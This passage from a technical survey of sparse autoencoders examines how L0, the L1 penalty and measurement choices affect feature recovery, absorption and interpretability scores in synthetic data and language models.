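| Mean L0 counting only activations above 0.5 | 57 | 28 |

A typical token has 60 active latents in A and 35 in B, and nearly half of those 35 are probably dense latents that carry little information about the token. B is much harder to interpret on the 10% of tokens where it has 180 active latents.

Raising λ would be a poor first response to B's mean L0 of 60, because raising it enough to remove the weak activations would also shrink the strong ones. On average, 32 of B's activations per token are below 0.5. If their directions are perpendicular, setting them to zero after training removes a vector with a squared length of at most 8, about 1% of a typical input's squared length. But removing them could do much more damage if their directions are similar, so it's important to measure reconstruction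 again after applying a cutoff.

### Measurement choices that change L0

L0 counts the activations above a cutoff, which is usually zero but in some tools is a small positive number. A positive cutoff excludes more activations when they are smaller. For example, a cutoff of 0.01 excludes far more when the inputs have mean norm 1 than when they have mean norm √d. If the decoder columns don't have length one, each activation should be multiplied by the length of its column before it is compared with the cutoff.

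Numerical precision can matter too. Lieberum and colleagues found that switching the language model and their JumpReLU SAEs from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) had a negligible effect on the curve of loss against L0. A ReLU SAE with many values near zero may be more sensitive, though, because a small rounding error can turn a latent on or off.

**First tokens and padding.** First tokens can have a very different L0 from other tokens because their norms are large. If a first token activates 400 latents and every other token activates 50, mean L0 is 55.5 in contexts of 64 tokens but 50.3 in contexts of 1,024. Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, can lower the mean. If a quarter of the positions are padding with an L0 of 5, a true mean of 50 becomes 38.75. Gemma Scope's evaluation uses 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and leaves out padding and the markers for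 the start and end of a text.

**Context length.** Later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations at those tokens contain more features. In Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs, the error rises quickly over the first few tokens and then gradually levels off. For SAEs on the MLP output, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. If later activations do contain more features, an L1 SAE will probably have a higher L0 on long contexts than on short ones. A TopK SAE's L0 is fixed, so only its error can rise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) avoids much of this effect by using only tokens after position 200 in contexts of 1,024.

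L0 may depend on the text used to measure it, since an SAE without a fixed number of active latents could easily use more on one kind of text than another. Gemma Scope's SAEs increased the language model's loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the training text was mostly English, but they don't report L0 for each kind of text.

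**Layer and site.** The table covers the ReLU SAEs for five of the twelve layers in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The original model's loss is 3.3.

| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 96.97% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.90% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.05% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.30% | 3.57 |

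At layer 0, 12 active latents per token explain more of the variance than 71 do at layer 9. With λ fixed at 0.05, Minegishi and colleagues also found that both L0 and MSE rose in deeper layers of the same model. An L0 of 50 might therefore be unnecessarily dense at an early layer and too sparse at a later one. Sites within a layer also differ. Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more than its MLP and attention SAEs did, although the unexplained variance was roughly similar.

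### ReLU and thresholded SAEs at equal L0

A nonzero JumpReLU activation is always above a learned threshold, whereas a ReLU activation can be arbitrarily close to zero. L0 counts a ReLU activation of 0.001 and a JumpReLU activation of 3 equally.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) explains why ReLU produces weak activations. When a latent's feature is absent, the encoder's output before the ReLU is usually low but not always negative, so some false activations get through. A more negative encoder bias removes them, but it also lowers the latent's activation when the feature is present. JumpReLU can raise the threshold without lowering the activations that exceed it.

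As an invented example, suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, each detecting a feature that has strength 3 when present. When the feature is absent, the encoder's output before any subtraction is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A ReLU SAE subtracts 1.5 from every output, while a JumpReLU SAE uses 1.5 as its threshold. Both fire on the same inputs, so they have the same L0.

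| | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when the feature is present | 1.5 | 3 |
| False activations per token | 22 | 22 |
| Average size of a false activation | 0.14 | 1.64 |
| False activations above 0.25 per token | 4 | 22 |

The two SAEs have the same L0, but ignoring activations below 0.25 removes most of the ReLU SAE's false activations and none of the JumpReLU SAE's. The ReLU SAE's false activations also barely affect its reconstruction. However, the two SAEs would probably not learn the same threshold. Raising the JumpReLU SAE's threshold to 2 would remove nearly all the false activations without changing its reading of 3, while the same change would reduce the ReLU SAE's reading to 1. A trained ReLU SAE may therefore reach a given L0 with fewer useful activations and more weak ones.

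Gao and colleagues found evidence of this in real SAEs. They described each latent's activity with simple token patterns and compared TopK with ReLU SAEs of the same width and similar L0. The patterns predicted a share of the TopK latents' activations more than 1.5 times as large as for the ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations. However, token patterns can't capture complex features, so some of the ReLU activations they missed may have been meaningful.

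Another way to account for weak activations is to calculate an effective number of active latents, which is the square of the sum of activations divided by the sum of their squares. If ten latents have activation 1 and fifty have activation 0.02, L0 is 60 but the effective number is about 12. Gao and colleagues use the same ratio to measure how many output tokens a latent affects. The ratio needs no cutoff, but it also falls when one activation is much larger than the rest, so it can't replace L0.

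### A protocol for fair comparisons

1. **Use the same tokens.** Evaluate every SAE on the same held-out text, with the same context length and the same positions excluded.
2. **Use the same cutoffs.** Report L0 with a cutoff of zero and again with a small positive cutoff, in shared units. Compute the reconstruction error both with and without the activations that the second cutoff removes.
3. **Compare curves.** Train each kind of SAE, at each width, with several values of λ that cover the range of interest. Equal steps in λ can leave gaps. For JumpReLU SAEs on synthetic data, *Sparse but Wrong* reports that L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of coefficients.
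4. **Interpolate to the same L0.** Gao and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs at an L0 of 128 by interpolating on logarithmic axes. For example, if an SAE's error is 0.30 at an L0 of 40 and 0.24 at 90, the estimate at 60 is 0.268. Don't extrapolate beyond the sweep. With released SAEs, the only option may be to choose the nearest L0, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* does when comparing layers, and the remaining mismatch should be reported.
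5. **Repeat with several seeds.** *Sparse but Wrong* uses three seeds per L0 for its main language-model sweeps. If the gap between two curves is no larger than the spread between seeds, the comparison hasn't found a clear winner.
6. **Give each width a fair chance.** Tune the learning rate separately and train until the error has nearly stopped falling. Then compare widths both at the same λ and at the same L0.

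Beside mean L0, a report of an SAE should include:

- the median number of active latents, with the 10th and 90th percentiles
- the number of latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and how much they add to L0
- L0 after the small cutoff, with the cutoff's value and units
- the dictionary width and the number of live latents
- λ, the activation scale and the form of the loss
- the layer, site, evaluation text, context length and excluded tokens
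- explained variance and the increase in spliced loss on those same tokens

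## How sparsity changes the latents when the true features are known

L0 and reconstruction error can't show whether an SAE's latents match features, and nobody has a list of a language model's features to check them against. In synthetic data, the features are known. The experimenter chooses the feature directions, decides which features appear in each example and how strongly, and adds them up. The experimenter then trains the SAE only on the sums and compares its decoder directions with the true ones. A cosine similarity of 1 means that a latent and a feature have the same direction.

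### Sweeps of λ on synthetic data

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early test of L1 SAEs. The data had twice as many features as dimensions, and the features had random directions. Some features were much more common than others, and some tended to appear together. The team scored each SAE by the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent, averaged over features. The score was high for λ between about 0.03 and 0.3 and dropped on both sides of that range. When λ was too low, an SAE could reconstruct the data well without finding the features.

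The best λ also depended on dictionary width. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all the features, but larger dictionaries needed a larger λ. Conjecture concluded that λ and width have to be searched together.

The team found that raising λ over part of the sweep hardly changed either term of the loss on a logarithmic scale, and recovery was high in that range. Soft thresholding is a likely reason. If every feature is well above λ/2 when present, raising λ somewhat shrinks the activations a little but removes none of them. A language model whose features range from very weak to very strong might have no such plateau. Conjecture's results on a small language model differed enough from the synthetic ones that the team wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

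Bal's July 2026 audit has a more detailed sweep, which uses 128-latent SAEs trained on the 8-dimensional toy model from the shrinkage test. The toy model represents 22 of its 32 features well. Recovery precision is the share of those 22 features that have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent.

| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | Recovery precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
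| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

For both kinds of SAE, the run with the lowest reconstruction error found the fewest features. The densest runs may have done little better than chance. In 8 dimensions, 128 random directions would match about 11% of features at this cutoff. The TopK SAE with k = 13 matched about the same share, and the L1 SAE at λ = 0.003 matched only slightly more, at 15%.

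Each feature is active on 5% of inputs, so about 1.1 of the 22 represented features are present at a time on average. Every SAE in the table has a higher L0 than that. The sweep therefore doesn't test an L0 that is too low, and the table doesn't show that sparser is always better.

Near an L0 of 4, TopK found all 22 features and L1 found about 17. The L1 figure had a standard deviation of 0.11 over three seeds, so the gap is probably real. But recovery precision slightly overstates both results. In a later rerun of the TopK SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. Those two features pointed almost exactly opposite to two others, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Recovery precision ignores sign, so it counts such a latent as a match for both features, but the ReLU in both kinds of SAE lets the latent fire for only one.

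*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026 preprint) reports much worse results for L1. Plascencia put 256 features into 64 dimensions and trained 20 SAEs at each setting. In this part of the study, half of the features were in "nested" pairs, where the second appears only when the first does. Each example contained about 6 features.

| λ | L0 | Median cosine similarity of the best latent | Features with a latent above 0.90 |
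|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.0003 | 75 | 0.51 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 78 | 0.57 | 15 |
| 0.003 | 115 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 0.58 | 0 |

Reconstruction was close to perfect throughout, but no SAE recovered the whole dictionary. Plascencia ruled out two simple explanations at λ = 0.003, since doubling the training time and switching from full-dataset updates to small batches both changed almost nothing. Small batches were so much faster that he could train 3,300 more SAEs across the planned grid of widths, coefficients and degrees of nesting. None of these recovered the whole dictionary either, but a third of them could not have, because they had fewer latents than there were features.

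However, all of these penalties were very weak. The loss has a factor of ½ on the squared error, so the threshold for perpendicular features equals λ, which was at most 0.01, while every feature that was present had a strength between 1 and 2. In this setup, λ = 0.01 corresponds to about 0.04 on Anthropic's scale, where the usual starting value is 5. L0 was more than ten times too high in every row and even rose with λ at the upper end. The peak at 0.003 was therefore found among SAEs that were all far too dense, and the study did not show what a penalty strong enough to bring L0 near 6 would do.

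### Why an L1 penalty favours merged latents

A strong penalty causes a different problem. Merging two features that appear together lowers the L1 penalty, and it still pays when the squared error is included. For two perpendicular features of strength 1, separate latents each have an activation of 1 − λ/2. Each latent adds λ²/4 to the squared error and λ(1 − λ/2) to the penalty, so the total loss is

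2λ − λ²/2

One merged latent along the diagonal has an activation of √2 − λ/2, and the loss is

√2λ − λ²/4

At λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.72 with the separate latents and 0.53 with the merged latent. The L1 loss is lower for the wrong dictionary, even though the correct one is available and reconstructs just as well apart from shrinkage.

Whether merging pays overall depends on how often the features appear apart. Suppose the SAE has two latents for these features, and compare the correct dictionary with one that keeps the first feature's latent but replaces the second with the merged direction. The merged dictionary does better when both features are present. It does worse when only the second is, because the merged latent points 45 degrees away from it. When only the first is present, the two dictionaries do equally well. (This assumes that the SAE finds the best activations for each input,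 and it leaves out the biases.)

| λ | Saved when both are present | Lost when only the second is present | Merging pays if "both" is more common than "second only" by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.471 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.207 | 0.6 |

λ determines how strongly two features must be associated before merging them lowers an L1 SAE's loss. At λ = 0.1, full merging lowers the loss only if the features almost always occur together. At λ = 1, it can do so even if the second feature appears alone more often than with the first.

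Nested features are the extreme case, in which the second feature never appears without the first. The last factor in the table then no longer matters, and the merged dictionary has the advantage at every λ that leaves both features above the threshold. Lowering λ shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it. "Dog" and "animal" might be such a pair. The SAE would have one latent for animals that aren't dogs and another for "dog plus animal". Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general feature and the general latent stops firing on dogs.

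Plascencia notes that a research agenda called MAIS contains a proof of this result for two nested features with the best possible activations. His trained SAEs contained no merged latents by his definition, which required a latent to lie very close to a combination of exactly two features. With such small values of λ, merging would have lowered the loss very little, so the absence of merged latents is weak evidence about ordinary L1 training.

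A penalty on the number of active latents creates the same wrong preference as L1, because it also falls when one latent replaces two. For this penalty, *HiPACE* (2026) derives a threshold for λ above which a dictionary with only the general direction beats one with a latent for each specific feature. The theorem compares only those two dictionaries, and mixtures of the two can do better than either.

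Merged latents also take up room in the dictionary. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, describes an SAE with three latents and three features, two of which are common and often appear together. The SAE may use its third latent for the common pair and leave out the rare third feature. At λ = 0.4, with all strengths equal to 1 and the third feature perpendicular to the others, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.194 each time the pair appears, and a latent for the rare feature lowers it by 0.64 each time that feature appears. The SAE therefore uses the latent for the pair if the pair is more than 3.3 times as common as the rare feature. A follow-up post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studies the same question experimentally.

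Till doubts that any λ avoids both problems, because lowering it reduces the sparsity that makes latents readable. He points out that Bricken and colleagues tried several coefficients and still found families of closely related latents, such as "the" in mathematical writing and "the" in physics writing. These could be combinations of "the" with a topic, or they could be real features of the language model. Till proposes a test but does not run it. He also suggests penalizing overlapping decoder directions, but that would be a mistake if the true features overlap.

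### L0 set too low or too high

*Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) mainly uses BatchTopK SAEs to study L0 separately from shrinkage. The true features in its main experiments are perpendicular, which makes the SAE's task about as easy as possible.

The smaller experiment has 5 features in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, A, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The authors then started another SAE from the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a bit of A's direction, but none of each other's.

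When the correlation was −0.4, the same four latents picked up a small negative component of A. The latents did not mix features when the correlation was zero. An L0 10% below 2 was enough to change what the latents represented, and the mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents were too distorted to match with features.

The larger experiment uses the 50-feature data from the width comparison, where the true L0 is 11 and the features have random correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

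- At 11, the SAE learned every feature.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst.
- At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an MSE of 4.88. Someone comparing the two on a plot of L0 against error would reject the correct one. When the SAE can't activate a latent for every feature present, its active latents can partly reconstruct the missing features. If feature A usually appears with feature B, adding some of A to B's latent lowers the error on average, even though it makes B's latent wrong.

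*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on an earlier experiment, found the same pattern with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the trained SAE had an MSE of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct dictionary. In one run where L0 fell from 10 to 2, the latents for rare features were worst while L0 was too high, and the latents for common features broke once it was too low.

Results differ on how harmful a high L0 is. An L0 of 8 left most latents completely broken in the 20-feature experiment, while an L0 of 18 left many intact in the 50-feature experiment, although both L0s were about 1.6 times the true value. An L0 that is too high isn't always safer than one that is too low, though that is a reasonable reading of the 50-feature experiment. Bal's densest SAEs, whose L0 was about 13 times the number of represented features present, matched hardly any features.

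Training an SAE at too low an L0 can leave it with incorrect latents even after the L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, starting one at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. Each moved steadily to the correct L0 of 11 over 25,000 steps and then stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. The authors think the mixtures learned at low L0 are a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. Nobody has repeated this test with an L1 penalty, but it is another reason to raise λ from zero during training, since the SAE then approaches its final L0 from above.

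On the same data, JumpReLU SAEs tended to stay near the true L0 as their coefficient changed. This resembles the plateau that Conjecture saw with L1, and the reason may be the same. If features are either clearly present or clearly absent, many thresholds separate the two cases equally well. In Bal's L1 sweep, however, L0 fell at every step. An L1 sweep therefore can't be relied on to level off at the right L0, though a flat stretch would be worth a closer look.

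### How far the proof goes

*Sparse but Wrong* also proves that training favors mixing features when L0 is too low. The proof starts with two perpendicular features and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. In the worked example, both features have strength 1 when present. The first appears alone 40% of the time, both appear together 40% of the time, and neither appears 20% of the time.

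With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs the first feature perfectly when it is alone. When both features are present, it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first latent is instead a mixture of the two features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.308 when the first feature is alone, but falls from 1 to 0.077 when both are present. The average error is then 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, less than half that of the correct dictionary.

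The second feature never appears alone in this example, so the two features are nested. The average errors don't depend on this nesting. The second latent points exactly along the second feature, so examples with only that feature would have no error under either dictionary. If they made up the remaining 20% of the data, the averages would still be 0.4 and 0.154. But because of the nesting, 0.154 isn't the lowest possible error. An SAE with one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both would reconstruct everything perfectly, and this is the same merged dictionary that the L1 loss favors.

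The general theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It says that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if, on some inputs, latent i fires while feature j is present but its own latent misses the cut. Tilting latent i slightly toward feature j then recovers some of the missing part. For a small tilt ε, the average error changes by about

−2ε × P × (average of mᵢmⱼ)

where P is how often this happens and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features when it does. Any harm the tilt does on other inputs is proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt always helps.

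The theorem assumes a TopK SAE with no biases and with the same directions in its encoder and decoder. These assumptions matter, because its predictions differ from the experiments in three ways:

- Strengths are positive, so mᵢmⱼ is positive and the theorem only ever predicts positive mixing. The paper remarks that the sign reverses for anti-correlated features, but nothing in the derivation makes it reverse.
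- The theorem predicts mixing between any two features that sometimes appear together, including unrelated ones. In the 5-feature experiment, unrelated features didn't mix.
- A TopK SAE set to the true average L0 still meets the theorem's condition, since some inputs have more features than the average. If five unrelated features each appeared 40% of the time, 32% of inputs would have more than two. BatchTopK, which the experiments used, avoids this by allowing more latents on some inputs than on others.

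The missing decoder bias probably explains the first two. Let rⱼ be the part of feature j that the reconstruction leaves out. With a trained bias, the average of rⱼ is zero, because otherwise a small change in the bias would lower the error. To do this, the bias adds a little of feature j to every reconstruction, which makes rⱼ slightly negative whenever j is absent. Tilting latent i toward feature j by ε changes the average error by

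−2ε × (average of fᵢrⱼ)

where fᵢ is latent i's activation. Since rⱼ averages zero, the average of fᵢrⱼ is the covariance between the two. It is positive if latent i tends to fire when some of feature j is missing. It is negative if latent i tends to fire when j is absent, and a negative tilt then helps by cancelling the bit of j that the bias added. For features that appear independently, it is about zero as long as one latent firing doesn't push the other out. That matches all three results of the 5-feature experiment.

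This argument extends to an L1 penalty if the features are perpendicular and the SAE finds the best activations, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove nothing about L1. Shrinkage lowers the reconstructed magnitude of every feature that is present by λ/2. If features i and j tend to appear together, latent i can reconstruct some of what latent j leaves out, so the correct dictionary is again not a local minimum. This pressure to mix features exists at every λ above zero and grows with λ, whereas under TopK it disappears once the SAE can activate enough latents.

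Suppose two features of strength 1 each appear alone on 1% of tokens and together on another 1%. If the first latent is correct, the second latent's best direction is about 10 degrees from the true feature's direction at λ = 0.4 and about 3 degrees from it at λ = 0.1. A latent with this small a tilt would still pass most tests of recovery, which often accept a cosine similarity of 0.90 (about 26 degrees). But a feature associated with many others could leave a small trace in all their latents.

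In this simple setting, a lower λ always gives more accurate directions. The sweeps show that in real training, a very low λ makes the directions less accurate, because the SAE then has so many active latents that it can reconstruct the data from many different sets of wrong directions. The best λ for recovering features is probably intermediate, as Conjecture found, and even at that value an L1 SAE would mix correlated features slightly.

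### Larger and more realistic data

An SAE with the correct L0 can still fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a much harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 of them present on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself) explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. With 32 features per dimension, many directions overlap, and finding them may be the harder part of the problem. These results don't include L1 SAEs.

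*SynthSAEBench* does include them, and its data is designed to look more like a language model's activations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, most of them arranged in trees where a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. Features also differ widely in frequency, and some are correlated. On average, 34 features are present at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real SAE probably has fewer latents than the language model has features.

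Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also built this benchmark, trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. They paired each latent with the feature closest to it in direction and treated the latent as a detector for that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. As L0 fell and the SAEs became sparser, precision rose and recall fell.

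F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but none of the SAEs used all of it at any L0 between 15 and 45.

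Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's activation cutoffs. Each probe's cutoff was tuned to give the best F1, while a latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. This lowers the scores of ReLU SAEs most, because their weak false activations count as firing. An L1 SAE might score noticeably better with a small cutoff for each latent.

For their later tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed L0 at 25, which they judged a good setting for most of the SAEs. This is below the true L0 of 34, as expected when the dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features. When they made the features more strongly correlated, the SAEs generally explained more of the variance, while F1 fell slightly. Mixing would produce this pattern, but the effect was much smaller than in the 50-feature experiment, perhaps because the trees already create strong associations.

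L1 SAEs gave their best result when the strength of each feature varied a lot between appearances. The standard deviation of the strengths ranged from 0.5 to 10, with average strengths of around 4 to 5 before negative values were removed. At the high end, L1 SAEs had the most accurate directions of all five kinds of SAE, measured by the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features. F1 fell for every kind as the standard deviation rose, because a weak appearance of a feature is hard to tell from overlap with other features.

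The authors don't know why L1 does so well there. One possibility is that an L1 penalty is the statistically natural choice when strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few very strong ones. Widely spread strengths are closer to that distribution than strengths clustered around 5. If this is the reason, the result could matter for language models, where a feature's strength may also vary a lot.

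In another variant, with trees up to six levels deep and two specific features under each general one, L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure at the same L0 of 25. Deep trees contain many nested features, which an L1 penalty rewards merging. The benchmark doesn't test whether a different λ would have helped.

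## How sparsity changes the latents in language models

Researchers have to judge latents in language models indirectly. They test whether a latent is easy to describe, whether it predicts a labelled concept, whether it misses cases it should catch, and whether changing it has the expected effect on the model. The best L0 depends on the test, and many of the sweeps that show this did not include L1 SAEs.

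*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison that includes L1. It covers seven kinds of SAE, including ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The table shows which L0 values tended to give the best scores. Its last column is from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which ran each test five times on one JumpReLU SAE to measure how much the score varied by chance.

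| Test | What it measures | Best L0 | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | Whether a written description predicts where a latent fires | Often low | 0.016 |
| One-latent probing | Whether a single latent predicts a labelled concept | Moderate | 0.035 |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent goes silent where a more specific one fires | High | Not tested |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact (Paris is in France) but not related ones (Parisians speak French) | High, above 400 | 0.004 |
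| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier | Moderate | 0.031 to 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting a few latents harms the classifier for one concept only | High, above 400 | 0.039 to 0.083 |

The last two tests deserve little weight. Chanin found that at some settings both tests' scores got worse as an SAE trained, and advises against using either. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their tests, but that range partly reflects these two. On Pythia-160M, the tests that rely on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns, perhaps because a small model represents those concepts less well.

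### Describing latents

The most direct test is to show people the text on which a latent fires most strongly and ask whether one explanation fits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran this test on their Gated SAEs and baseline L1 SAEs, using 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters didn't know which kind of SAE a latent came from. Their answers of "yes", "maybe" and "no" scored 2, 1 and 0.

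The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than the L1 latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The L1 latents were therefore about as interpretable or slightly less so. The study provides little evidence about the effect of L0, because each SAE contributed only five latents on Pythia and eight on Gemma.

Language models can rate many more latents than people can. In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini writes a description of a latent from examples, then reads 14 new passages and predicts which ones activate it. Two of the passages contain the latent's strongest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the random passages, always answering "no" scores 71%, so a score of 84% is only 13 percentage points above that baseline.

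Scores on this test often rose as L0 fell, which fits the original reason for using the L1 penalty. But a latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the language model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The latents from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated explanation but much higher on probing.

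### Probing for labelled concepts

Sparse probing starts with labeled texts, such as headlines marked by whether they ran on a front page. The researcher finds the k latents whose activations differ most between the two groups of texts, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. With k = 1, a high score means one latent tracks the concept fairly well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 such datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they found that JumpReLU SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary width mattered little. They therefore used the highest L0 available at each width for most of their tests. Even so, SAE probes did worse on average than ordinary classifiers trained on the activations. The study also used TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, but no SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

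*Sparse but Wrong* uses the same benchmark to look for the best L0 for probing. Its BatchTopK SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens, with three seeds at each L0. Probing performance peaked near an L0 of 200 on both layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, even on large models, and the paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

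In a separate set of SAEs, trained on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly at low L0, but BatchTopK's performance dropped much faster at high L0. With 16 latents per probe, F1 scores across the sweep ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so even a badly chosen L0 lowered F1 by no more than about 0.06.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU degrades less because each latent learns its own threshold. After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to every latent, which may be too low for some and too high for others. In their BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed. They think the single threshold explains this, in which case no single L0 was right for the whole dictionary.

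L1 SAEs might also decline slowly at high L0, since each ReLU latent has its own bias and so its own effective threshold. SAEBench gives some support for this. Among its SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing scores of any kind of SAE. Weak ReLU activations may partly explain this, because an L1 SAE that has them needs a higher L0 to have the same number of useful latents active.

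That result could also be noise. Karvonen and colleagues say that their probing scores fell within a narrow range, and Chanin estimates that a lead of less than 0.035 on this test isn't reliable from a single evaluation.

The declines on either side of the peak also don't tell us equally much. A denser SAE keeps more of the activation, so missing information is an unlikely reason for probes to get worse above an L0 of 200. The latents themselves probably match the concepts less well. Below the peak, there are at least three possible explanations:

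- The SAE may have dropped the concept altogether.
- It may have divided the concept among more latents than the probe can use.
- Its latents may have become mixtures of correlated features, as they do in synthetic data when L0 is too low.

### Latents that miss cases

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied whether latents recognise the first letter of a word, which is a convenient test because the right answer is always known. It used the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

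One SAE, at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

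To check that the model used this information, the team removed the "short" latent's contribution from the activation, which had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction first, removing the rest had little effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

The study counts a case as absorption when none of the main latents for a letter fire, a probe on the activation still identifies the letter, and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption was more common in sparser SAEs and in wider ones. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because this definition excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or the effect is spread across several latents.

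Sparser SAEs also tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while denser SAEs showed the opposite. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter, and the team warns against treating these ranges as optimal.

A low absorption score doesn't guarantee a good latent. Absorption requires that the main latents don't fire, so a latent that fires on nearly every word would show almost none. Some of the improvement at high L0 may therefore come from latents that fire too readily. Comparisons of absorption across a sweep should also report precision.

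Chanin and colleagues also found feature absorption in the L1 SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but they report the results by layer, not by L0. SAEBench covers a range of L0 values, using a measure that also counts partial absorption. Absorption fell as L0 rose, and the L1 SAEs had more of it than every other kind. Raising λ lowers L0, so it is likely to make absorption worse in an L1 SAE.

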